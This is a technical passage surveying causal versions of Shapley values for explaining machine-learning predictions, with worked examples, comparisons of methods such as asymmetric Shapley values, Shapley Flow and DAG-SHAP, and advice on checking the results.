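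Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, but coffee has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of 0, while a standard version of SHAP gave it 1.95, more than half of the 3.24 it gave smoking. The researchers used ordinary SHAP values from a model without coffee as the true values for smoking and stress, which were 5.22 and 0.25. Causal SHAP gave close values of 5.35 and 0.26. In a second simulation, where diet and sleep affect heart disease through body mass index, it gave sleep 2.24 instead of the true value of 3.64, but its total error was the smallest of the six methods.

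They also used two medical datasets, on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They added the features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 and 0.627, compared with 0.855 and 0.626 for standard SHAP. These differences are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Features that predict well also score highly on this test, whether or not they are causes. Learning the graph was fast. For the first dataset, PC took 0.26 seconds and IDA 1.56 seconds, compared with 366 seconds for the Shapley values.

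### Putting the prediction in the graph

A different approach is to learn which features cause the prediction itself. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) developed it for image classifiers. These models take pixels as input, but people want explanations in terms of features such as the shape of a bird's wing. A list of such features is rarely complete, so a feature and the prediction are likely to have hidden common causes.

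Sani and colleagues collect the features and the model's prediction for many images and treat the prediction as one more variable. They then apply FCI, an algorithm similar to PC that allows for hidden common causes. The only causal knowledge they have to supply is that the prediction doesn't affect the image. The learned graph can contain three kinds of edges between a feature and the prediction:

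| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| Feature ↔ prediction | The two share a hidden cause, and the feature is not a cause of the prediction |
| Feature ∘→ prediction | The feature may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the link |

They first tried this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on horizontal and vertical bars, and made triangles more common in images with horizontal bars. Then they left horizontal bars off the list of features. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and found that triangles only shared a hidden cause with the prediction. The second finding also suggests that an important feature is missing from the list.

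When the analysis was repeated on 50 random resamples of the data for a network that sorts photographs of birds into nine groups, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most consistent causes of the prediction. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most consistent causes were fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and cloudy areas in the lungs, all of which doctors associate with pneumonia. These results are plausible, but the true causes are unknown, and the X-ray analysis used only 240 images. The method also doesn't give the size of each effect or explain single predictions.

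### Mistakes in the graph

A wrong graph doesn't change the sum of the Shapley values, so the explanation still looks complete.

Reversing an arrow moves credit between a cause and its effect. In the example with humidity, suppose an analyst puts the weather before the season and assumes a hidden cause within the weather group. Season's value then changes from −40 to 0 and temperature's from +20 to −20, while humidity's stays at −20. Temperature had raised the prediction because the day was warm for winter, but now it lowers the prediction because the day was cold.

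Leaving out a hidden common cause can give a feature too much credit. Suppose a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. Apnoea and weight have a correlation of 0.8, of which 0.3 is the effect of weight on apnoea and the rest is due to genes that affect both. An analyst who draws only the arrow from weight to apnoea treats the whole 0.8 as an effect, which makes weight's causal Shapley value more than two and a half times as large as it should be.

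Leaving out a feature can also hide a cause completely. Sani and colleagues give an example in which a prediction depends on the product of two features, Z₁ and Z₃, which are correlated because they share common causes and because Z₃ affects Z₁. Suppose the product has a coefficient of 100, both features average 0 and their covariance is 0.8. When Z₁ is 0, its correct Shapley value is −½ × 100 × 0.8 = −40. If the analyst omits Z₃ and adjusts only for the other features, the result is 0, and Z₁ appears to have played no part in the prediction.

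## Dividing credit between a cause and its effects

Two analysts can agree on the causal graph, the formula and every expected prediction and still divide the credit differently. On the winter day with season −1 and temperature −0.2, everyone who accepts the graph season → temperature → prediction will calculate the same four numbers, relative to the average prediction:

- v(none) = 0
- v(season) = −80
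- v(temperature) = −20
- v(both) = −20

The shares of season and temperature must add up to −20, but the four numbers don't determine how to divide it. The causal Shapley value weights both orders equally, which gives −40 for season and +20 for temperature.

### Adding causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose giving different orders different weights:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i)]

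The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, Frye and colleagues give weight only to orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. For the winter day, this leaves only the order with season first, so season gets −80 and temperature gets −20 − (−80) = +60.

They also describe the opposite choice, which adds effects before their causes and so favours immediate causes. This order gives 0 to season and −20 to temperature. The symmetric values, −40 for season and +20 for temperature, are halfway between the results of the two orders.

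Unequal weights preserve every property of Shapley's rule except symmetry, which requires that two features get equal shares if they always change v equally. Frye and colleagues see giving up symmetry as an advantage. Suppose altitude exactly determines air pressure and a model has both as features. We learn the same about the prediction from either one, so symmetry requires an equal split. But someone who knows that altitude causes the pressure may want to credit altitude alone.

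Adding causes first also makes the shares easier to interpret. In the bicycle model, temperature's share becomes 100 × temperature − 80 × season, which is positive exactly when the day is warmer than expected for its season. For a winter day at −0.6, which is warmer than the expected −0.8, the symmetric rule gave temperature −20, while the asymmetric rule gives it +20. The asymmetric rule also gives a root cause its whole total effect. In the earlier diabetes model, a large breakfast had no total effect on the log-odds, and its value changes from −1.6 under the symmetric rule to 0 under the asymmetric rule.

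The method can use partial causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and left the order within each group open. They averaged each feature's values over many people to measure how much it contributes to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric value reflects an effect of sex only if the assumed causal directions are right, and they warn that a wrong causal order cancels the method's benefits.

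In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded as 178 measurements. Symmetric values spread the credit over the whole second. When they added the measurements in order of time, the resulting asymmetric values fell to about a hundredth of their initial size after the first 25 measurements. They also trained a separate model for each length of recording, and the accuracies closely matched the running totals of the asymmetric values. So each asymmetric value measures how much accuracy a measurement adds once the earlier ones are known. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the early measurements are not special in themselves, and adding the measurements backwards would probably move the credit to the end.

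### An arrow of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when an analyst adds an arrow that makes no difference. Their example is the exclusive-or function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average prediction is ½. At the input (0, 0) the prediction is 0, so the shares must add up to −½.

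Knowing only one feature doesn't change the expected prediction, because the other is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The feature that comes first therefore contributes 0, and the one that comes second contributes −½. Averaging over both orders gives each feature −¼.

Suppose the analyst draws an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with strength zero. The data, the formula and every v stay the same, but the asymmetric rule now allows only the order with X₁ first. In the table, ε is the arrow's strength, and the two features are equal with probability (1 + ε)/2.

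| Assumed graph | Symmetric causal values (X₁, X₂) | Asymmetric values (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow | (−¼, −¼) | (−¼, −¼) |
| X₁ → X₂, strength 0 | (−¼, −¼) | (0, −½) |
| X₂ → X₁, strength 0 | (−¼, −¼) | (−½, 0) |
| X₁ → X₂, strength ε | (−¼, ε/2 − ¼) | (0, ε/2 − ½) |

As the arrow gets weaker, the symmetric values approach the values without an arrow. The asymmetric values don't, which is a serious problem in practice because analysts often can't tell a very weak effect from none.

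The jump occurs only when features work in combination, as they do in most modern models. The formula in the bicycle example only adds up its features, so season's asymmetric value shrinks smoothly to 0 as we reduce the 0.8 toward 0.

Another weakness of Frye and colleagues' method is that it uses the conditional v. If obesity and sleep apnoea vary together only because of shared genes, neither comes first, so the method gives obesity the same undeserved credit as conditional Shapley values do. Heskes and colleagues point out that the choice of orders is separate from the choice of v. An analyst can add causes first and still use the interventional v, which gives obesity 0 in this case.

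### How people assign credit

Heskes and colleagues cite psychological arguments for both rules. The argument for the symmetric rule is a theory, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, that people judge causation by imagining different scenarios. Averaging over orders resembles this, because season changes before temperature in one scenario and after it in the other. The argument for the asymmetric rule comes from work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman, which suggests that people give most of the credit or blame for a chain of events to its root cause.

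Neither argument comes from a study of how people understand explanations of predictions. Heskes and colleagues conclude that the asymmetric rule may be better when there is a clear order in time, and that the symmetric rule is much less sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

### Crediting arrows instead of features

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, reject both rules. Suppose four features form a causal chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, in which each feature always equals the one before it, and the formula uses only X₄. The asymmetric rule gives all the credit to X₁ and none to X₄, although changing X₄ would change the prediction. The symmetric causal rule gives each feature a quarter, so X₁ gets less credit only because its effects are also in the graph.

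This can easily happen, as it did with a model that predicted a person's risk of death from US health survey data. The marginal value of serum protein was −0.09, but its asymmetric value was 0 because Wang and colleagues had added a variable called "blood protein" to the graph as a cause of serum protein. This variable received −0.08 of the credit.

Their solution is to give credit to arrows. The method compares the case under study with a background case, such as an average day. Each arrow carries the current value of a cause to its effect, and at the start all variables have their background values. The procedure is then:

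1. Start from the variables that have no causes in the graph, and put the arrows out of each variable in a random order.
2. Send the new value along the next arrow. The variable at its end recalculates its own value and passes it on at once, until the change reaches the prediction.
3. Credit the change in the prediction to every arrow on the path it took.
4. When all the arrows have carried their new values, repeat with other orders and average the results.

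Averaging is necessary because changes can overlap. If a formula returns 1 when either of two features is 1, and both have changed from 0 to 1, then undoing either change alone doesn't affect the result. Averaging over the orders of the changes gives each arrow a credit of ½.

For the winter day, the graph needs one more variable for the other influences on temperature, which made the day 0.6 warmer than winter days usually are. With an average day as the background, the credits are:

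| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season → temperature | −80 |
| Other influences → temperature | +60 |
| Temperature → prediction | −20 |

Wang and colleagues use these credits to explain why other methods give conflicting values. They define an explanation boundary as a cut through the graph that separates the root causes from the prediction. Everything on the prediction's side counts as the model, and the arrows that cross the boundary are its inputs. If the boundary is directly before the prediction, only the arrow from temperature crosses it, and that arrow's credit of −20 is the marginal value. If the boundary is directly after the root causes, the arrows with credits of −80 and +60 cross it, and these credits are the asymmetric values.

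Wang and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The credits of the arrows that cross any boundary add up to the prediction minus the background prediction.
- An arrow that crosses two boundaries has the same credit for both.
- An arrow that never changes the result gets 0.
- The credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' credits.

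The total credit flowing into each variable therefore equals the total flowing out. Here, −80 and +60 flow into temperature, and their sum, −20, flows out.

They also applied the method to the census data, in one example comparing a 30-year-old married professional with a 39-year-old clerk who had never married. Age had a marginal value of 0 but an asymmetric value of 0.13, as large as that of any other feature. Capital gains had a marginal value of 0.22 but an asymmetric value of only 0.07. Either list alone would have described the model incompletely, while the credits of the arrows showed both the direct effects and the paths from age through other features.

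Averaged over 1,000 people, the marginal, conditional and asymmetric values gave similar impressions of which features mattered most. Only the credit assigned to the arrows showed that age and sex each had direct and indirect effects of opposite signs. This result depends on a graph that Wang and colleagues call oversimplified, and they compared all 1,000 people with the same background person.

In a test with linear models, Shapley Flow had an error of 0 for both direct and indirect effects. Marginal values had no error for direct effects but did for indirect ones, and conditional and asymmetric values had errors for both. The test gives an advantage to methods that report the two effects separately, because a single number for each feature can't equal both when they differ.

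The method's main drawbacks are practical. It needs a complete graph and a fitted function for each variable, and a graph with many arrows is hard to read, so Wang and colleagues displayed only the ten largest credits. The method also doesn't divide the prediction among the features. The credits on the arrows leaving each feature add up to its total effect, which is −80 for season and −20 for temperature, and these total effects sum to −100 instead of −20.

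### Crediting features for what they add

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* also intervenes on arrows, but it does divide the prediction among the features. Its method, DAG-SHAP, is named after the directed acyclic graph, a causal graph without loops. Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that one effect receives from one cause, without changing what the cause's other effects receive from it. DAG-SHAP credits each arrow by averaging over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's share is the total credit of the arrows out of it.

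The paper sets four conditions for dividing credit:

- Causality: the shares depend on the effects of interventions and not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Externality: a feature can get credit for working in combination with its own effects, which requires orders in which these come first.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence and not for what it inherits from its causes.

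According to the paper, only DAG-SHAP meets all four:

| Method | Condition it fails | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal values | Causality | They ignore that features affect each other |
| Conditional values | Causality | An effect gets credit for what it reveals about its cause |
| Symmetric causal values | Causality | They set an effect to its actual value without first setting its cause |
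| Asymmetric values | Externality | A cause never comes after its effects |
| Shapley Flow | Efficiency and exogeneity | The features' credits don't add up, and only root causes have an influence of their own |

The objection to conditional values is sound if we want to measure effects. The objection to symmetric causal values is less convincing, because setting the temperature while leaving the season alone is a well-defined intervention, and it doesn't change what we expect the season to be. That objection rests on a view about fairness, that temperature shouldn't get credit for a value partly caused by the season. The objection about exogeneity doesn't apply to Shapley Flow as Wang and colleagues used it, because they attach an extra variable to each feature to represent its own influence, like the "other influences" on temperature above.

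### A worked example with a maximum

In the paper's main example, the feature X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the feature X₂ is X₁ plus an independent term with the same distribution. The formula is f = max(X₁, X₂), and the case to explain is (1, 2), with a prediction of 2.

X₂ is never smaller than X₁, so the average prediction is the average of X₂, which is 1. The shares must therefore add up to 1. For the symmetric causal values we need two more numbers. Setting X₁ to 1 raises the average of X₂ to 3/2, so v(X₁) = 3/2. Setting X₂ to 2 makes the maximum 2, so v(X₂) = 2. The shares are:

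φ(X₁) = ½(3/2 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = ¼

φ(X₂) = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 3/2) = ¾

DAG-SHAP has three arrows to set: X₁ → X₂, X₁ → prediction and X₂ → prediction. If we set only X₁ → prediction, the formula receives 1 from X₁, while X₂ keeps its own usual distribution, which runs from 0 to 2. The expected value of max(1, X₂) is then 7/6. The arrow X₁ → X₂ has to come before X₂ → prediction, which leaves three orders:

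| Order | Credit of X₁ → X₂ | Credit of X₁ → prediction | Credit of X₂ → prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂, X₁ → prediction, X₂ → prediction | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X₁ → X₂, X₂ → prediction, X₁ → prediction | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X₁ → prediction, X₁ → X₂, X₂ → prediction | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Average | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 |

X₁ gets 4/9 + 1/18 = ½, and X₂ also gets ½. The symmetric rule gives X₂ more because, when X₂ comes first, it gets credit for its whole value of 2, including the part that comes from X₁.

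*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* reports different numbers, (3/4, 5/4) for the symmetric rule and (3/2, 1/2) for DAG-SHAP, because it uses a baseline of 0. It concludes that DAG-SHAP is right to give X₁ more credit than X₂. But the other expectations in its calculation average over the features' usual distributions, so to be consistent the baseline should be the average prediction, 1. With that baseline, DAG-SHAP gives the features equal credit. The paper also prints 5/4 where the expected prediction should be 7/6. This mistake raises the credit of one of X₁'s arrows and lowers that of the other by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the totals.

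The asymmetric values for this example are also (½, ½). DAG-SHAP and the asymmetric rule always give the same values for formulas that only add up their features, such as the bicycle model, so the winter day again gets −80 and +60. The paper shows a difference with the formula X₁ × X₂, where X₁ is again uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ times an independent uniform term, and the case is (1, 1). Measured from the average prediction of 1/6, the asymmetric values are (1/3, 1/2), while DAG-SHAP gives (5/12, 5/12). DAG-SHAP gives X₁ more credit because in one of the three orders its direct arrow comes last, when X₂ already has its full value. But DAG-SHAP gives the same result here as the symmetric causal rule.

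DAG-SHAP is also sensitive to arrows of zero strength. In the exclusive-or example, adding such an arrow from X₁ to X₂ puts X₁'s direct arrow before X₂'s in two of the three orders. This changes the values from (−¼, −¼) to (−1/6, −1/3), a smaller change than under the asymmetric rule.

### The experiments with DAG-SHAP

The paper tests the method by comparing its shares with correct ones. To calculate the correct shares, it splits each cause into copies, one for each arrow that leaves it, and calculates asymmetric values for the copies. It then takes the sum of the values for a feature's copies as the feature's correct share. The table shows the average error of each method with a neural network as the model.

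| Method | Simulated data | Census income | Young men's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest errors with boosted decision trees, even after a correction for random sampling error. But the experiment should test DAG-SHAP's idea that each arrow is a separate contributor, and the benchmark already assumes this by splitting a cause into one copy per arrow. The results therefore show that the software calculates these shares accurately, but not that the shares are the right ones. The comparison also did not include Shapley Flow.

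The method is fast enough for larger graphs. On a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, explaining one case with 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads, and two independent runs differed by about 5%.

### Contributions to uncertainty

Janzing and colleagues, who defended marginal values, later developed intrinsic causal contribution, which measures how much of the uncertainty about a variable originates at each point in the graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* describes it as dividing the variance or entropy of a target variable among the disturbances, written as U₁ and U₂ in the bicycle example. The value of a set of disturbances is how much knowing them reduces the uncertainty, and Shapley's rule then divides the total.

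In the bicycle example:

prediction = 100 × temperature = 80 × U₁ + 100 × U₂

U₁ has a variance of 1. Since temperature also has a variance of 1, U₂ must have a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The variance of the prediction is therefore 6,400 + 3,600 = 10,000, so season contributes 64% and temperature 36%. Temperature gets credit only for the variation that doesn't come from season, even though it is the only feature in the formula.

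Intrinsic contributions describe the whole dataset and have no sign, so they can't explain why one winter day got a low prediction. Computing them also requires more than a causal graph and data, because different disturbances can fit the same graph and data.

### The history of one case

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, define Shapley values for a single event. The methods so far start from an average case and set features to their actual values. Lee and colleagues start from the actual case and ask what would have happened if some of its features had been more typical. They call the answer the natural total effect of a set of features Z:

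NTE(Z) = actual result − expected result if Z had the values of a randomly chosen case

Features that Z affects respond to the change, while everything else about the case, including its unobserved disturbances, stays the same. A feature's counterfactual Shapley value is its average contribution to the NTE over all orderings of the features.

On the winter day, an average season would have raised the temperature to 0.6 and the prediction to +60, so NTE(season) = −20 − 60 = −80. The NTE of temperature alone is −20, as is the NTE of both features together. The counterfactual Shapley values are therefore −40 for season and +20 for temperature, the same as the causal ones.

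The difference matters when an individual's unobserved characteristics change the effect. Suppose a drug cures half of all patients and does nothing for the rest. Nobody recovers without it, and a random half of patients take it. The average recovery rate is 25%. Among patients given the drug it is 50%, so the do-Shapley value of taking it is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 for everyone who took it.

| Patient who took the drug | do-Shapley value | Counterfactual Shapley value |
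|---|---|---|
| Recovered | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Did not recover | +0.25 | 0 |

If the patient recovered, the drug must work for her, and without it she would have stayed ill. Half of patients take the drug, so with a random patient's treatment she would have had a 50% chance of recovery, and the value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she didn't recover, the drug doesn't work for her, so it made no difference.

Lee and colleagues prove that their values have three properties:

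- A feature gets 0 if changing it could not have changed the result in any situation consistent with the observations.
- A feature gets a value other than 0 whenever some other method that meets the first condition would give it one, apart from rare coincidences.
- A cause gets more credit if it is less normal.

The last property explains why people blame a forest fire on lightning and not on oxygen, although the fire needed both. Oxygen is almost always present, so replacing its actual level with its typical level changes nothing.

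The disadvantage is that counterfactuals are hard to establish. Two models can fit the same observations, and even the same experiments, and still give different predictions of what would have happened to one patient. Lee and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower bounds for their values from interventional data in an experiment with images of coloured digits.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a case in which the history matters even more. A fictional bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Changing either her sex or her credit score alone would not have got her the loan. Suppose that half of applicants are men and half have good credit, independently of each other. The average approval rate is then 25%, and her sex and her credit each get a causal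 Shapley value of −1/8.

Most people would say that the bank rejected Alice because she is a woman, since it never looked at her credit. But a bank that checked credit first would have the same formula, so no method that uses only the inputs and outputs can tell the two banks apart. The graph therefore has to include the credit check as a variable. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* holds some variables at their actual values while it changes others. If Alice had been a man and had still not failed a credit check, she would have got the loan. The paper's score averages over many choices of which variables to hold fixed. Holding variables fixed makes the score rank Alice's sex above her credit, when it would otherwise rank her credit higher.

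### Facts and conventions

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask whether the two sides would expect different results from some experiment or observation. By this standard, several of them are about facts:

- whether season affects temperature, and how strongly;
- whether obesity affects apnoea or shared genes affect both;
- whether a certain patient would have recovered without the drug;
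- whether the bank looked at Alice's credit score.

Some of these facts may be impossible to find out, but they are not matters of choice.

The choice between −40 and −80 for season is different. Both rules use the same graph and the same four values of v, so no experiment on the weather or the formula could favour either. They differ in what they compare the temperature with:

| Rule | Season | Temperature | Comparison for temperature |
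|---|---|---|---|
| Causes first, and DAG-SHAP | −80 | +60 | What is normal for the season |
| Effects first | 0 | −20 | What is normal for the year |
| All orders equally, and counterfactual Shapley values | −40 | +20 | The average of both comparisons |
| Shapley Flow, arrows leaving each feature | −80 | −20 | What is normal for the year, without dividing the prediction |

User studies could show which rule for dividing credit people find most helpful, and conditions such as efficiency or symmetry can eliminate some rules. But anyone who rejects a condition can also reject the rule that follows from it, as Frye and colleagues do with symmetry.

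The exclusive-or example involves both kinds of disagreement. Whether there is an arrow is a question of fact, but how much should depend on a very weak arrow is a matter of choice. This is a good reason to prefer the symmetric rule when the graph is uncertain. When the order of events is clear, as it is for season and temperature, the bicycle company's manager is more likely to ask whether the day was warm or cold for the time of year, and adding causes first answers that question. With only two features, an analyst can report the four values of v instead of choosing a rule, and readers can use them to calculate any of the shares in the first three rows.

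## Reading and checking the results on real data

With seven features, v has 128 values instead of four, so readers usually see only the shares. They need other ways to find out how much the shares depend on the chosen version, and whether a difference between two versions comes from a real causal relationship or a mistake.

### Two days at 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues compared the versions on the Washington data, which cover every day of 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, for 100 rounds on 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the rest. Their causal order is the trend (days since January 2011), then the season, then the weather.

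Marginal values explained the predictions almost entirely by temperature. Causal values gave the season much more credit for high predictions in summer and low ones in winter. The difference is easiest to see on two days with nearly the same temperature and prediction:

| | 10 October 2012 | 3 December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 13 °C | 13.27 °C |
| Compared with the time of year | Cool | Warm |
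| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |
| Marginal values | Mostly temperature | Nearly the same as in October |
| Asymmetric values | Mostly season | Mostly season |
| Causal values | Both season and temperature | Both, but divided differently from October |

Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal values here because they distinguish the two days without giving nearly all the credit to the season.

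The comparison leaves out a large part of each prediction. Both predictions are more than 1,500 rentals above the average of about 4,500, probably because of the trend, since rentals had grown for almost two years. The comparison also uses only one of the two numbers for the time of year, the cosine, which separates winter from summer. On 10 October the cosine is close to 0, and most of the information about the season is in the sine, which separates spring from autumn.

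In *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen repeated the study in 2025 with a newly trained model. The model's typical error on new days was about 800 rentals, far more than the difference of 124 between the two predictions above. Explaining why December's prediction is slightly higher therefore helps us understand the model but reveals little about real demand. Jullum and colleagues also repeated the study and found the same general pattern. Asymmetric values gave more weight to the season and were near zero for temperature, while marginal values showed the reverse.

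### A hidden problem with the trend

Olsen's code calculates the season's cosine and sine from the trend. Day 648, for example, can only be 10 October 2012. The assumed graph puts the trend before the season, so setting the trend should also fix the season. If we add causes first and know the exact distributions, the trend should get all of the season's credit, because adding the season afterwards should change nothing.

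The season still got a lot of credit because Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features have a joint normal distribution. This assumption captures only straight-line relationships, and over two whole years there is almost none between the day number and the cosine. When Olsen instead used decision trees or regression, more flexible methods that can capture the curve, the asymmetric values of the trend varied more and those of the cosine became less negative. We would expect this if these methods had partly captured the link between the day number and the season.

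The season's large share is defensible if "trend" means the growth of the business, which doesn't change the time of year, but then the graph should reflect that. An analyst could put the trend and the two season numbers into one group with a hidden common cause, the calendar date. Setting the trend would then not change the season, whatever method estimates the distributions.

Olsen also reports the error score that the shapr package uses to compare estimation methods. With the normal distribution, it was about 1.38 million for marginal values, 1.12 million for conditional values, 1.11 million for causal values and 0.32 million for asymmetric conditional values. The asymmetric score is lower because these values use only the 20 sets of features that respect the causal order. Of these, 16 contain the trend and both season numbers, compared with 16 of all 128 sets. Predictions are easier to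 approximate when more of the important features are known, so the lower score doesn't mean that asymmetric values are more accurate.

### A robot arm and a lever

Engineers know much more about the causal structure of a machine than about the weather. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) explains a neural network that controls a small robot arm. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a penalty for every step at which the lever was more than 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) from a target angle. It trained in two simulators and then controlled the real arm.

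The network has eight inputs, which Remman and colleagues put in this order:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Target angle of the lever |
| 2 | Angles of the arm's three joints |
| 3 | Opening of the gripper; horizontal and vertical distance from the gripper to the lever |
| 4 | Current angle of the lever |

Remman and colleagues assumed that features in the same group affect each other. The network has four outputs, one for the movement of each joint and one for opening or closing the gripper. They chose three moments to explain from 15 runs on the real arm: pushing the lever with a closed gripper, grasping it and pulling it.

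In general, marginal values were larger for the two distances, while causal values were larger for the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the distances accounted for more than half of the total size of the marginal values for three of the four outputs. The shift toward the joints makes sense because moving a joint moves the gripper, which changes its distance from the lever.

The results for the lever's current angle are harder to defend. At the moment of grasping, the angle had the lowest causal values overall, although a robot surely needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. Remman and colleagues call this curious and suggest that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the order.

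The graph also contained arrows they believed to be false. The software required every feature to have a place in the order, so the graph showed the target angle as a possible cause of everything else, and the joints as causes of the gripper's opening. This probably did little harm for the target angle, because its marginal and causal values were about the same.

One sentence in the paper states that marginal values represent only indirect effects, but the abstract makes clear that "indirect" should be "direct".

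### How far rankings move

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* compares two versions on the same medical model, a random forest that predicts relapse in patients with colorectal cancer from their genes, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. The researchers trained the model on 676 patients and tested it on 169 others. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients by risk. The model's C-index was 0.754, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

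Without the genes the C-index was 0.731, so they might seem unimportant. But tumour stage carries some of the same information, and genes may affect the stage. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* therefore divides the 0.254 above chance in two ways:

| Feature | All orders equally | Genes before tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
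| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the genes are 1.4 times as important as tumour stage in the first and 2.8 times as important in the second. In a small simulation in the same paper, the gene variable went from half as important as another feature to twice as important, which changed the ranking.

Both columns use the conditional v, so the table shows the effect of the order, not the difference between direct and total effects. The paper warns against reading its values as causal without further assumptions. It did not use causal Shapley values because they require knowing whether hidden common causes or mutual influence explain the correlation between genes and features such as age, which doctors often don't know.

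The choice of v can change rankings more. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the rankings from marginal sampling with those from conditional sampling, which draws from similar cases. It measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For California house prices, τ was between 0.47 and 0.58, so about a quarter of feature pairs changed order. For insurance data, τ was between 0.80 and 0.82, so about one pair in ten changed order. The largest changes involved strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. The paper uses marginal sampling by default but recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

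### Checking the calculation

The easiest check is to add up the shares. For one day in the Washington data, Jullum and colleagues report an average of 4,537 rentals and these conditional Shapley values:

| Trend | Cosine | Sine | Temperature | Perceived temperature | Wind | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2,049 | −1,018 | +87 | −244 | −226 | +211 | −435 |

The total is 863, which should be the model's prediction for that day. If the two differ, the analyst may have left out a feature, used the wrong average or mixed probabilities with log-odds. A match doesn't show that the causal graph is right, because the Shapley formula makes the total match even when the graph is wrong.

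Some published descriptions of the method would fail this check. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs* (2026), a study of patients with suspected urinary stones, describes replacing one feature at a time with values from other patients while holding the rest at their actual values. It states that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average. This is true for formulas that only add up their features, but not in general. For the exclusive-or function at (0, 0), replacing either feature at random raises the expected prediction from 0 to ½. Each feature therefore gets −½, for a total of −1, but the prediction minus the average is −½. The software may have calculated correct Shapley values anyway, but readers can't tell from this description.

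Sampling error is another reason for caution, because the values above came from 40 of the 128 sets. Jullum and colleagues also report standard deviations. For another day in the same output, the value of temperature was −550 with a standard deviation of 493. If its causal value were −300, we couldn't tell whether the difference came from the graph or from chance. Olsen used all 128 sets to calculate causal values for 144 days in 33 seconds, so this much uncertainty is unnecessary with seven features.

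We can also test the software on a case with a known answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* provides one with its chain X → M → Y. Suppose X is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the noise added at M and at Y has a variance of 0.1. The best prediction of M from the other two is then ½X + ½Y. For a case where all three variables are 1, the prediction is 1, the average is 0.5, and the correct shares are:

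| Version | Expected prediction if only Y is known | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.889 | 0.306 | 0.194 |
| Causal | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Asymmetric, X first | not needed | 0.5 | 0 |

Each version gives different shares, so an analyst can tell from the result which one the software calculated. An analyst who asks for causal values and gets 0.306 and 0.194 probably forgot to enter the causal order.

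A fitted model adds its own errors. Heskes and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on the exclusive-or function, each with 100 simulated cases, for several strengths of the arrow between the two features. They then compared the average and spread of the networks' Shapley values with the theoretical values. If a method gives values far from the true ones even in a simulation with a known graph and only two features, we have little reason to trust it on real data.

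### Checking the graph

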